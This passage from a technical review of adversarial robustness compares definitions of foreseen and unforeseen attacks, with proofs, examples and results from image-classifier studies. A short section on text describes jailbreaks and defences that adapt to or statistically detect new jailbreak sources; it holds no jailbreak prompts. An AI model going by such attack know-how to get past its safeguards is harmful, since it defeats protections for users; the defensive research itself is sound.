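The knowledge set in *MultiRobustBench* closes this loophole. Dai and colleagues first define a perturbation function, which takes an input x, its label y and a model h, and returns the most damaging allowed input:

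P_C(x, y, h) = the x′ in C(x) that maximises ℓ(h(x′), y).

Here C is a threat model. The paper prints x in place of x′ inside the loss, which would make every choice equally damaging. In Definition 3.2, a knowledge set K_learner is a set of perturbation functions, and a defender is restricted to K_learner if its learning algorithm uses information only about functions in that set when choosing a model. Such a defender can therefore pick the best of twenty models by their StAdv scores only if StAdv is in K_learner.

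The definition is part of a game between a learner and an attacker:

1. The environment sets a threshold γ, the set K of perturbation functions that can occur at test time, and a knowledge set K_learner with no more members than K.
2. The learner chooses a learning algorithm and obtains a model h from the training data, using only K_learner.
3. The learner wins if the error of h against K, divided by the lowest error that any available model could achieve against K, is at most γ. Otherwise the attacker wins.

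If the best possible model fails on 40% of pictures and γ is 1.25, the learner can fail on up to 50% and still meet the goal. The 2022 paper instead requires L_T(f) to fall below a small fixed threshold. A very strong adversary may make that threshold impossible to meet, but a learner can still get close to the best achievable result.

The game does not specify how to combine errors on several attacks. Options in the paper include an average weighted by how often each attack occurs, the largest error on any one attack, and a separate threshold for each attack. The largest error can be well below the failure rate under the union of the attacks if different attacks fool the model on different pictures.

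Comparing K with K_learner gives three settings. With full knowledge, the two sets are equal, as when a model trains on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes and then faces the same three. With partial knowledge, the sets differ but overlap. Dai and colleagues place unforeseen attacks here. In their example, the learner knows only about ℓp changes, but the adversary can make any change that doesn't alter a human's classification. With no knowledge, the sets don't overlap, as when a learner prepares for imperceptible changes and the adversary can use only visible patches. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge more realistic than no knowledge for images, since an attacker who invents a new method can still use the old ones.

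The knowledge set is the best of these definitions for setting the rules of a contest. It separates what the learner may use from what the attacker can do, handles any number of attacks, and covers tuning as well as training. But it compares lists of attacks rather than the pictures they can produce. Taken literally, it implies that a learner who knows only the ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 has no knowledge of the ℓ∞ attack at 4/255, because the two attacks are different functions. When calculating one of the benchmark's scores, Dai and colleagues sensibly avoid this by counting smaller budgets of a trained attack as known, which amounts to using inclusion within a single type of attack.

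The condition that K_learner has no more members than K also excludes an easy case, in which a learner prepared for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks meets an adversary limited to the same ℓ2 attack. Here K_learner has three members and K has one. Under the inclusion definition, this adversary is foreseen.

The paper itself reverts to the empirical sense when it classifies perceptual adversarial training, the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, as a partial-knowledge defence because the attacks in its evaluation "were not used during training". If K contained only those attacks, the overlap would be empty and the right label would be "no knowledge". The classification is correct only if K also includes the perceptual attack that the model trained on, as it does in the benchmark.

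### When the defender finds out

In both the inclusion definition and the knowledge-set game, the defender's role ends once it has produced a model. In *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) point out that people who run a deployed model keep learning about attacks and can update the model. The paper gives the attacker and the defender separate knowledge sets, K_attacker(t) and K_defender(t), containing the threat models each knows about at time t. Publishing an attack adds it to both sets. An attacker's private discovery goes only into the attacker's set, and a weakness found by the company's own security team goes into the defender's set.

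The authors call the resulting goal continual adaptive robustness. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, the 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues, states a simpler version with a single set K(t), which contains every attack that the defender has discovered by time t. The loss at time t is the union risk over these attacks,

L(h, t) = E[ max over P in K(t) of ℓ(h(P(x, y, h)), y) ].

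The definition also needs two loss tolerances, with 0 < δ_known < δ_unknown, and a grace period Δt. A defence that deploys the model h_t at time t achieves continual adaptive robustness if, at every t > 0:

- L(h_t, t) ≤ δ_unknown when the defender discovered some attack less than Δt ago;
- L(h_t, t) ≤ δ_known otherwise.

Each attack thus passes from unknown to known. It does not count until it is discovered, counts under the looser tolerance during the grace period, and counts under the stricter tolerance after that. The definition does not require one threat model to contain another.

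Suppose a company that has long known about ℓ∞ attacks deploys a model on day 0. The company tolerates a failure rate of 0.5 for known attacks and 0.7 after a new discovery, with a grace period of 14 days. On day 30, an attacker works out how to fool the model by shifting pixels and keeps the method secret. The company's security team discovers it on day 100. The two papers set different requirements for this case.

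| Period | 2025 definition | 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 30 | ℓ∞ failures at most 0.5 | ℓ∞ failures at most 0.5 |
| Days 30 to 100 | ℓ∞ failures at most 0.5 | failures under both attacks at most 0.7 |
| Days 100 to 114 | failures under both attacks at most 0.7 | failures under both attacks at most 0.7 |
| After day 114 | failures under both attacks at most 0.5 | failures under both attacks at most 0.5 |

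Between days 30 and 100, a model that fails on 95% of pictures with shifted pixels can meet the 2025 definition, because the attack is not yet in K(t), even though the attacker is exploiting it freely. The same model violates the 2024 definition from day 30. The company can check the 2025 condition on any day, but it cannot check the 2024 condition without knowing what attackers are keeping secret, so the 2024 version is better suited to a simulation or an investigation after the fact.

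In the 2024 version, the attacker's secret discovery has the strange side effect of loosening the requirement on old attacks. A model that fails on 65% of pictures under ℓ∞ attack violates the requirement on day 29, but it complies on day 31 if it fails on no more than 70% under both attacks together. The same paper defines a more demanding property, adversarial resilience, which keeps the stricter tolerance for previously seen attacks even when a new one appears. Resilience is also harder to achieve because the defender has only the altered inputs that arrive after deployment, often without their labels, and no description of the new threat model.

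Robustness to old attacks needs this protection because updating a model can undo earlier gains. Dai and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that simple fine-tuning on a new attack reduces robustness to previous ones. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) rules this out by assumption, in a model where attacks arrive in rounds and D_t is the set of attacks that the defence resists in round t. The paper assumes that D_(t+1) contains every vulnerability reported in round t, and that D_t ⊆ D_(t+1). It warns that keeping a test for an old attack in a database doesn't satisfy the second assumption if the defence has started failing that test again.

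The 2024 paper also restates unforeseen robustness in terms of sets. It requires the union of the defender's sets to be strictly smaller than the union of the attacker's sets "for some input x", while the 2022 definition requires this almost everywhere. The attacker who can put stickers on road signs, and who gains new options on only 30% of photographs, now counts as unforeseen. But the new condition is too loose because it doesn't restrict what happens on the other inputs. An attacker with one extra option on a single picture and fewer options on all the rest would also qualify.

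### The same three pairs under each definition

The table below keeps the training fixed to make the differences easier to see. The model trains only on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, and each column gives a different target.

| Definition | ℓ2, 0.03 | ℓ∞, 12/255 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion (2022) | foreseen | unforeseen | incomparable |
| Not used in training | unforeseen | unclear, since the type is familiar but the budget is new | unforeseen |
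| Knowledge set, K = the target attack alone | no knowledge | no knowledge | no knowledge |
| Knowledge set, K = the target and training attacks | partial knowledge | partial knowledge | partial knowledge |
| Continual adaptive robustness | unknown until discovery, then known | unknown until discovery, then known | unknown until discovery, then known |

The inclusion label depends on the adversary's strength relative to the training threat model, so it changes with the size and shape of the target. The labels from the empirical sense and the knowledge set depend on information, so they would stay the same if the ℓ2 radius were 5 instead of 0.03, although an adversary with a radius of 5 could do far more damage. In continual adaptive robustness, an attack's label depends only on when the defender learned about it.

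Inclusion is the most useful of these definitions for proofs, which can start from the fact that if T contains S, then L_T(f) is at least L_S(f) for every model f. The fact that a model was never trained on an attack implies no such inequality. On a strict reading, neither of the two ℓp targets in the table was used in training, yet one can never cause a higher risk than S and the other can never cause a lower one. Not every proof needs inclusion, however. The 2025 bound by Dai and colleagues on the difference between two adversarial losses holds whether or not one threat model contains the other.

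The knowledge set is the better choice for a benchmark, because entrants can follow a list of forbidden attacks without working out whether one set of perturbations contains another. The list must cover tuning as well as training. Organisers should still check inclusion where they can, because a benchmark that tested ℓ∞ models on the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.03 would reward them for robustness to attacks they had in effect already trained on.

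People who run a deployed system mostly need to know how long a new attack will keep working, and only the time-indexed definition includes a term for that. That definition is not enough on its own, because operators also want to know whether a new attack lies inside S. If it does, the model may need no update.

### Attacks on text

Researchers developed these definitions mainly for images, where N(x) usually has a formula. N(x) is harder to define for text. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) points out that text also has no equivalent of an invisible change, since a reader can see any altered letter or word. Researchers therefore use rules of thumb meant to preserve meaning, such as changing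 one character or replacing words with synonyms. *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) describes attacks that change characters, words or whole sentences, and argues that there are too many possible attacks for training to cover easily.

Some text threat models do have a precise form. *InfoBERT* (2020) represents each word by its embedding, a list of numbers a language model uses in place of the word. The adversary may replace every word in a sentence, as long as each new embedding is within a Euclidean distance ε of the old one and a human would still give the sentence the same label. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five permitted substitutes, there are 6^20 possible sentences, or about 3.7 million billion, before excluding those a human would label differently.

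Inclusion can still be easy to establish. Raising ε only adds sentences, so the threat model with a larger ε contains the original one, whatever the human judge decides. Let T(x) be every text that a human would label the same way as x. By definition, it contains the whole *InfoBERT* set, along with paraphrases that have more words. For a model trained on the *InfoBERT* set, an adversary that can choose any text in T(x) would be unforeseen, even though nobody could list all of those texts.

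In practice, a training program cannot ask a human about every sentence, so it has to drop that condition and search by embedding distance alone. The resulting S(x) may contain sentences that differ in meaning from x, because embeddings often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together. Checking whether S(x) lies inside T(x) would then require more human judgements than anyone can collect.

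With jailbreaks, even the form of T(x) is unclear. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model produce harmful content that its safeguards should block. The attacker does not have to stay close to any original text, and can use a story, a code or another language. The 2024 position paper by Dai and colleagues lists jailbreaking among the applications where defenders need to adapt quickly, partly because the full space of changes in language is so hard to formalise.

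Work on jailbreaks therefore defines "unforeseen" by what the defender knows and when. *Rapid Response* (2024) studies defences that adapt after seeing a few examples of a new jailbreak, and tests them separately on the observed strategies and on an "unseen variant" of each. The defender can recognise a successful jailbreak only after the model has sent its answer, so at least one attack has to succeed before the defence can respond. "Unseen" here means a modification of a strategy the defender already knows, so success on these variants is weak evidence about an entirely new strategy.

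Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, replace the comparison of sets with a statistical test. Their defender has examples from several known sources of jailbreaks and monitors a stream of new attack prompts, one window at a time. For each known source, the defender calculates a p-value, which is low if the prompts in the window look unusual for that source. The defender reports an unseen source only when the evidence against every known source is strong. If an unseen source differs clearly from all the known ones, the probability of detecting it approaches one exponentially fast as the window grows.

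The test can work without anyone writing down S or T, but it compares how prompts are distributed rather than whether one set contains another. A new source might produce mostly familiar prompts and an occasional one that no known source would produce. The test could easily miss such a source, even though the rare prompt might be the one that gets past the defense.

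## What is guaranteed when the target lies inside the training threat model

If the adversary is foreseen, the model's risk under attack cannot exceed its risk on the training threat model. To prove this, suppose T ⊆ S, and let f be any model.

1. At almost every x, T(x) lies inside S(x), so max over x′ in T(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ≤ max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y).
2. Averaging both sides over the data distribution gives L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f).

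The first line holds because the most damaging input in T(x) is also in S(x), so the maximum over T(x) cannot exceed the maximum over S(x).

The proof uses no property of the model or the loss, and S doesn't have to be the set used in training. If a designer trains at 8/255 but can only bound the risk at 4/255, the same argument bounds the risk for every adversary inside the smaller ball. Dai and colleagues note that a learner that gets L_S(f) below ε also gets L_T(f) below ε. The designer doesn't need to know T, only that it lies inside S.

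The bound can be very loose. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The model misclassified 51.0% of CIFAR-10 test images when attacked within that limit, but only 13.2% of unaltered images. An adversary that can't change anything is foreseen, but the inequality guarantees only that the model's failure rate against it is no higher than L_S(f), which is at least about 51%.

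### From the sample to the population

Since the learner has only a sample, Dai and colleagues split the difference between the target risk and the risk measured on the sample:

L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)].

The first bracket is the threat-model generalisation gap and the second is the sample generalisation gap. For a foreseen adversary the threat-model gap is zero or negative, so L_T(f) exceeds L̂_S(f) by at most the sample gap. Bounding that gap is the usual problem of statistical learning, with a worst-case loss in place of the ordinary one. In Definition 3.5, a learning algorithm "robustly sample generalizes" if, for any data distribution,

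P[ L_S(f) ≤ L̂_S(f) + ε(m) ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where f is the model that the algorithm produces from m random examples. Dai and colleagues leave the bounds themselves to earlier papers.

A separate test set gives a simple bound of this kind. Suppose we fix the model before looking at the test set, use the zero–one loss, and know the exact worst case for each of 10,000 test pictures. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. If we use the test set to choose the best of 200 training epochs, the margin grows to about 2.0 points. Dai and colleagues chose epochs this way for most of their models. Sampling error is therefore a fairly small problem compared with finding the exact worst case for each picture.

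For the guarantee to be useful, L_S(f) must be small, and the learner must have an upper bound on it. Dai and colleagues write that the learner can compute L̂_S(f), but for large networks, attacks give only a lower bound on L̂_S(f). Suppose one attack on S fools the model on 30% of pictures, and a better attack limited to T, a subset of S, fools it on 50%. Every altered picture in T(x) is also in S(x), so L̂_S(f) is at least 50% and the inequality still holds.

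### A foreseen attack on perceptual adversarial training

Both conditions failed in the perceptual defence of Laidlaw and colleagues. They measured distance with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares how a neural network processes two pictures. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run both pictures through an image network and record the activations, which are the numbers that its layers compute.
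2. Scale the activations at each position in a layer to length one, then divide by the square root of the number of positions in that layer.
3. Join the results into one long vector φ(x) for each picture and take the Euclidean distance ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

The evaluations used AlexNet, an early image network, to measure the distance. Across the attacks in the study, the average AlexNet distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people said the original and altered pictures differed.

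Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is adversarial training with S(x) = {x′ : ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε}. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with ε = 1 and attacked it with ε = 0.5. As long as the same AlexNet measures both distances, the smaller ball lies inside the larger one and the adversary is foreseen. The model correctly classified 71.6% of unaltered pictures, 26.6% under perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD), a version of PGD for this distance, and 9.8% under the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA). LPA subtracts a penalty for exceeding the distance limit from its objective, raises the penalty if the result is still too far away, and finally moves the picture back inside the ball if necessary.

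So the model failed on at least 90.2% of the test pictures under T, and therefore under S as well. The inequality holds, but L_S(f) was not small. Testing with PPGD alone would have given a failure rate of only 73.4%. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the choice of algorithm mattered even more. Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPGD and LPA on one PAT model, each with two ways of moving pictures back into the same ball, and measured accuracies of 45.2%, 28.7%, 4.2% and 2.4%.

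One likely reason for the high risk is that PAT trains with a shorter search, Fast-LPA. It takes 10 steps and runs once, while the LPA used for testing takes 40 steps per search and repeats the search with different penalties. Training also attacks only the pictures that the model classifies correctly without an attack. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained another version of PAT with attacks on every picture, accuracy under LPA rose from 2.1% to 6.5%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 82.4% to 74.5%.

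Fast-LPA also omits the final step that moves images back into the ball, so some training images lie outside S(x). With a bound of 0.5, adding this step cut one model's accuracy under the union of ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and Recolor attacks from 21.9% to 5.8%. The model therefore trained on a wider range of images than the stated bound implies, and someone who relied on that bound could wrongly conclude that a slightly larger target was new to the model.

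That model used "self-bounded" PAT, in which the network being trained also measures the distances. Its S changes with every update to the network, so there is no fixed training threat model to compare with T. The AlexNet version avoids this problem.

### What the 2022 perceptual results measure

Dai and colleagues added variation regularisation to PAT and tested it again. This regularisation is a penalty, with weight λ, on how much the model's outputs vary within S(x). The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly, with one column for each combination of training bound and λ. The column for bound 1 and λ = 0 repeats the figures of Laidlaw and colleagues.

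| Test | Bound 0.5, λ = 0 | Bound 0.5, λ = 0.05 | Bound 0.5, λ = 0.1 | Bound 1, λ = 0 | Bound 1, λ = 0.05 | Bound 1, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.6 | 86.9 | 85.1 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 72.5 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38.8 | 34.9 | 31.4 | 28.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 44.3 | 40.6 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 35.1 |
| StAdv | 5.8 | 9.4 | 44.9 | 64.5 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| Recolor | 60.8 | 64.6 | 80.5 | 67.5 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
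| Union of the four attacks above | 2.1 | 3.7 | 24.9 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 28.8 |
| PPGD, 0.5 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 26.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| LPA, 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 18.5 | 30.8 |

By the paper's definition, every PPGD and LPA result here is for a foreseen adversary. T equals S for the models trained at bound 0.5 and lies strictly inside S for those trained at bound 1. The paper's abstract says PAT with the penalty achieves state-of-the-art robustness on unforeseen attacks, and its introduction lists a 21-point gain on LPIPS attacks. That gain, from 9.8% to 30.8% under LPA, is real progress in reducing L_S(f), but it isn't evidence about targets larger than S.

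The other attacks don't fit the definition of unforeseen either. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 adversarial pictures from these four attacks averaged an AlexNet distance of 1.13 from the originals. Some were therefore outside the ball of radius 1, so the union of the four is not a subset of S. The union also doesn't seem to contain S, because with bound 1 and λ = 0, at least 18% of pictures were still classified correctly under all four attacks but not under LPA at half the training bound. The union is therefore probably incomparable with S. Dai and colleagues did not add S to this union, although they did add S in their main experiments.

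Even the best result under LPA leaves a failure rate of at least 69.2%.

### Enlarging S until it contains T

Enlarging S is the obvious remedy when T lies outside it, but it can also help when S already contains T. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one model on StAdv at the usual bound and another at double that bound, then attacked both at the usual bound. The first model's accuracy was 53.9% and the second's was 76.1%. For Recolor, the figures were 65.0% and 81.2%. In both cases, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by less than 2.5 points. Laidlaw and colleagues conjecture that training on a wider range of changes helps robustness carry over to new pictures, which would mean a smaller sample generalisation gap. However, in the 2026 experiments across a continuum of budgets, a larger budget reduced accuracy under small changes.

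MAX training, which Dai and colleagues take from Tramèr and Boneh, prepares a model for several kinds of attack. For each training image, the program runs every attack and trains on the altered image with the highest loss. This is adversarial training on the union of the threat models. The compute required grows with the number of attacks. Picking one attack at random for each training step takes less compute, but in Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments it gave 0.7% accuracy under the union of four attacks, compared with 14.7% for training on the average loss and 21.4% for training on the maximum.

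Dai and colleagues applied MAX training to ℓ∞ changes of 12/255, ℓ2 changes of 1, StAdv and Recolor, then tested on the same four, so T equals S throughout. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and WRN-28-10 is a much wider network than ResNet-18.

| Data set and network | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | Recolor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.81 | 41.76 | 36.74 | 38.90 | 63.99 | 27.23 |
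| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 80.98 | 29.78 | 38.25 | 9.83 | 57.60 | 4.98 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 67.26 | 29.00 | 41.48 | 42.98 | 59.11 | 26.12 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | 69.32 | 38.57 | 64.36 | 57.04 | 59.34 | 37.25 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 52.06 | 13.29 | 19.35 | 8.01 | 26.42 | 5.04 |

The ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fails on nearly three in four images, even though its training included every attack in the test. The result for WRN-28-10 is far worse, mostly because of StAdv. Dai and colleagues suggest that 100 epochs of training may have been too few. This is plausible for a large network, but they didn't test this explanation, and the ResNet-18 was trained for the same number of epochs.

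They also say that MAX results should be viewed as an upper bound on performance, since MAX uses information about the target. This is a reasonable expectation but not a theorem, and a WRN-28-10 trained only on ℓ∞ changes, with variation regularisation, reached 13.26% on the union. Having T inside S doesn't ensure that training finds a model with low risk on S.

Tests against several attacks can also overestimate robustness if any of the attacks searches poorly for adversarial examples. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks from new random points, so restarts might lower the accuracies in their original MAX paper.

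### Changes that alter the true label

S can't grow without limit, because S(x) would eventually include images whose true label differs from that of x. Adversarial risk still uses the original label, so if an attacker turns a 3 into a 5 within the budget, a model that answers "5" counts as wrong.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call the opposite mistake an invariance adversarial example. In this case, people see a new label, but the model keeps the old one. They write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a different label. Training at any budget above ε*(x) pushes the model towards this mistake.

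Researchers altered MNIST digits within an ℓ∞ budget to measure how often this changes the label people give. Their program started from 100 test digits and looked for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With a budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the researcher on 26%. With a budget of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. Labels can therefore change well below the budget of 0.5, at which any digit can be turned into a uniform grey square.

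Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no allowed change can alter the model's answer on a given picture. The certificate covered 87% of the test digits at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the human labels 12% of the time.

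This model meets both conditions for the guarantee, since L̂_S(f) is at most 13% and this bound is proven. The proof is correct, but it uses the wrong labels for some members of S(x). If 88% of digits can change label within the budget and the model provably keeps its answer on 87%, then at least 75% of digits have an altered version that the model misclassifies. The certificate is still useful because it also covers smaller targets, such as an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, where a change is much less likely to turn one digit into another.

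Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because the digits in MNIST are all centred and upright, and probably few of them resemble the altered ones. A model can rely on features that predict the label within the data set and are hard to change, even if people don't use them. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than one half, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST.

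The limit is less clear for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that, on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people and changes of 32/255 can blend one class into another. The usual radius of 8/255 is well below both. But no single radius suits every change. In one of their ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible, so a ball large enough to include the noise also includes the pineapple image.

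A better distance would help, but a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels, we could keep one labelled example of each class and classify any new picture without error by giving it the label of the nearest example. This argument applies to LPIPS too. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, people noticed 45% of the LPA changes to ImageNet-100 pictures at a bound of 1. People can notice a change and still see the same object, but a much larger bound would be hard to justify.

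### Certificates that cover more than S

The inequality requires only a set on which the risk has an upper bound, so a certificate can sometimes extend the guarantee beyond S. *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) does this for ReLU networks, a common type of network that divides the input space into flat-sided regions and acts as a linear function plus a constant within each.

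Suppose a model's answer is constant on an ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ and on an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞, and neither ball contains the other. In d dimensions, the largest ℓp ball inside their union has radius

(ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p).

The formula comes from finding the shortest perturbation that leaves both balls. This perturbation moves one coordinate by ε∞ and spreads the remaining ε₁ − ε∞ evenly over the others. With thousands of coordinates, each of the others moves very little, so the radius is small.

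The convex hull of the two balls has much more room. The largest ℓp ball inside it has radius

ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞ and 1/p + 1/q = 1. This radius doesn't depend on d. For p = 2 and a whole-number ratio ε₁/ε∞, it simplifies to √(ε₁ε∞). With ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the hull contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1, while the union contains one of only about 0.02.

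To apply this to a correctly classified image x, Croce and Hein measure the distance from x to the nearest side of its region and to the nearest decision boundary within it. They take the smaller of the two distances, once in the ℓ1 norm and once in the ℓ∞ norm. The model's prediction is constant on the two balls with these radii. Because the region is convex and the model is linear within it, the prediction is also constant on the convex hull of the two balls. The two radii therefore give a certified radius for every ℓp norm in between.

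If S is the union of the two balls in the example, the certificate completely covers an adversary with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, even though that adversary is incomparable with S. This proves the earlier conjecture about neural networks wherever the linear region is large enough. Croce and Hein therefore add a term to the training loss that pushes the boundaries of the linear regions and the decision boundaries away from the training images. They report the first networks with non-trivial proofs of robustness to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes at the same time, on four data sets.

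The method cannot certify anything outside the region, even if the model's answer stays the same much further out. It also does not cover an adversary that recolours pictures or shifts their pixels, unless every picture that adversary can produce falls inside the hull.

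## Why a strictly larger target removes the guarantee

For an unforeseen adversary, the inequality from the foreseen case is reversed, so L_T(f) ≥ L_S(f) for every model f. A designer who wants L_T(f) to be small needs an upper bound on it, but L_S(f) is only a lower bound. A lower bound can't show that a model is safe, though it can rule one out, since a network that fails on half of all pictures under S fails on at least half under T. Dai and colleagues write that it is unclear how much larger L_T(f) is than L_S(f).

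### Two points on a line

Suppose the input is a number that takes only two values, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1, each with probability 1/2. The learner trains against an adversary who can move an input by up to 0.4, so S(−1) runs from −1.4 to −0.6 and S(1) from 0.6 to 1.4. The real adversary can move an input by up to 0.6, so T(−1) runs from −1.6 to −0.4 and T(1) from 0.4 to 1.6. T strictly contains S at both inputs, so the adversary is unforeseen.

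The table compares three classifiers under the zero–one loss. The first two output +1 above a threshold and −1 below it. The third outputs the correct label within 0.4 of each point. Everywhere else it outputs the wrong label, which is +1 for negative numbers and −1 for positive ones.

| Classifier | L_S | L_T | Errors within T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | inputs from 0.4 to 0.5, which the adversary reaches from x = 1 |
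| Correct only within 0.4 of each point | 0 | 1 | every input more than 0.4 from its original |

No test within S can distinguish these classifiers, because all three are perfect there. Neither more data nor knowledge of the whole data distribution would help the learner, since every new example is a copy of one of the same two points.

The third classifier is admittedly contrived, and a sensible learner would probably pick the threshold at 0, which leaves equal room on both sides. That works if the adversary has the same reach from both points. Now take two other targets, each of which strictly contains S:

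- T₁(−1) runs from −1.5 to 0.5, and T₁(1) from 0.55 to 1.5.
- T₂(−1) runs from −1.5 to −0.55, and T₂(1) from −0.5 to 1.5.

A threshold at 0.52 has zero risk under T₁, and one at −0.52 has zero risk under T₂. But the input 0 belongs to both T₁(−1), where the correct label is −1, and T₂(1), where it is +1. Whichever label a classifier gives to 0, its risk is at least 0.5 under one of the two targets. So no method of choosing a classifier from S and the data can work for both targets.

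The risk under a strict superset can be higher but doesn't have to be, as the threshold at 0 shows. Something similar happens with real networks. Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 47.47% on CIFAR-10 under S. The accuracy stayed at 47.47% when they added Recolor to S, but fell to 4.38% when they added StAdv instead.

### Which part of the gap grows

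The total gap (Definition 3.4 in Dai and colleagues' paper) has two parts, the sample gap and the threat-model gap. In the two-point example, the sample gap is zero for all three classifiers, so the threat-model gap accounts for the entire difference between them. Extra examples can shrink the sample gap, but they don't change the threat-model gap for a fixed model.

Recent theory suggests that the sample gap is the easier part. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) shows that when a learner knows which changes the adversary can make, robust learning needs no more examples in the worst case than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework in which the learner must, with high probability, come close to the lowest risk in some class of classifiers.) This result doesn't make the computation any easier, so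 it's compatible with the high values of L_S(f) that trained networks have in practice.

Definition 3.6 is the counterpart of Definition 3.5 for the threat-model gap, with an allowance that depends on T as well as on m. Let f be the model that a learning algorithm produces from S and m random examples. The algorithm robustly generalises to T, with allowance ε(T, m), if for every data distribution

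P[ L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f) + ε(T, m) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Definition 3.7 combines the two. It requires an allowance ε₁(m) for the sample part and an allowance ε₂(T, m) that is valid for any threat model T, with ε₁(m) + ε₂(T, m) ≤ ε(T, m). Adding the two bounds gives

L_T(f) ≤ L̂_S(f) + ε(T, m).

Each of them can fail with probability up to δ, so the sum holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The allowance has to depend on T because some targets are much harder than others. For the threshold at 0 in the two-point example, an allowance of zero is enough when T has radius 0.6. At radius 1.2, the adversary can push both points across the threshold, and the allowance must be 1. Dai and colleagues would like ε(T, m) to be small for reasonable targets, such as imperceptible changes, and expect it to be large or infinite for unbounded ones. Infinite values matter only for losses without an upper limit, such as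 cross-entropy, which grows indefinitely as the probability that the model gives to the correct label approaches zero. The zero–one loss never exceeds 1, so an allowance of 1 is always enough but guarantees nothing.

Definition 3.7 rules out very little because the allowance may be infinite. Any algorithm that meets the condition on the sample part also meets the whole definition if we set ε₂(T, m) = ∞ for every T. The definition is more useful as a template for theorems. Deriving a small ε(T, m) from assumptions about the model is the hard part, and even then, a learner that doesn't know T can't calculate which value applies.

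A classifier can have a small threat-model gap and still be useless. In the two-point example, a classifier that always answers +1 has L_S = L_T = 0.5 whatever T is, so its gap is zero. If the adversary could replace any input with any other, this would be the best classifier available, because every classifier that uses both labels would have a risk of 1. More generally, the gap under the zero–one loss can't exceed 1 − L_S(f), so a model can narrow its gap by getting worse on S. The gap therefore needs to be read together with L_S(f).

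### Querying the unknown target

In Dai and colleagues' setting, the learner trains only against the weaker adversary. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, also leave T unknown but let the learner query it through a "perfect attack oracle". Given a classifier and a labelled example (x, y), the oracle either confirms that the classifier is correct on all of T(x) or returns an input in T(x) that the classifier gets wrong.

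Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, connects the oracle to an online learner, which is a program that updates its classifier after each mistake:

1. Ask the oracle about the current classifier on each training example in turn.
2. If the oracle returns a misclassified input, pass it to the online learner with the correct label, and continue with the updated classifier.
3. Stop after a full pass through the training set without an error.

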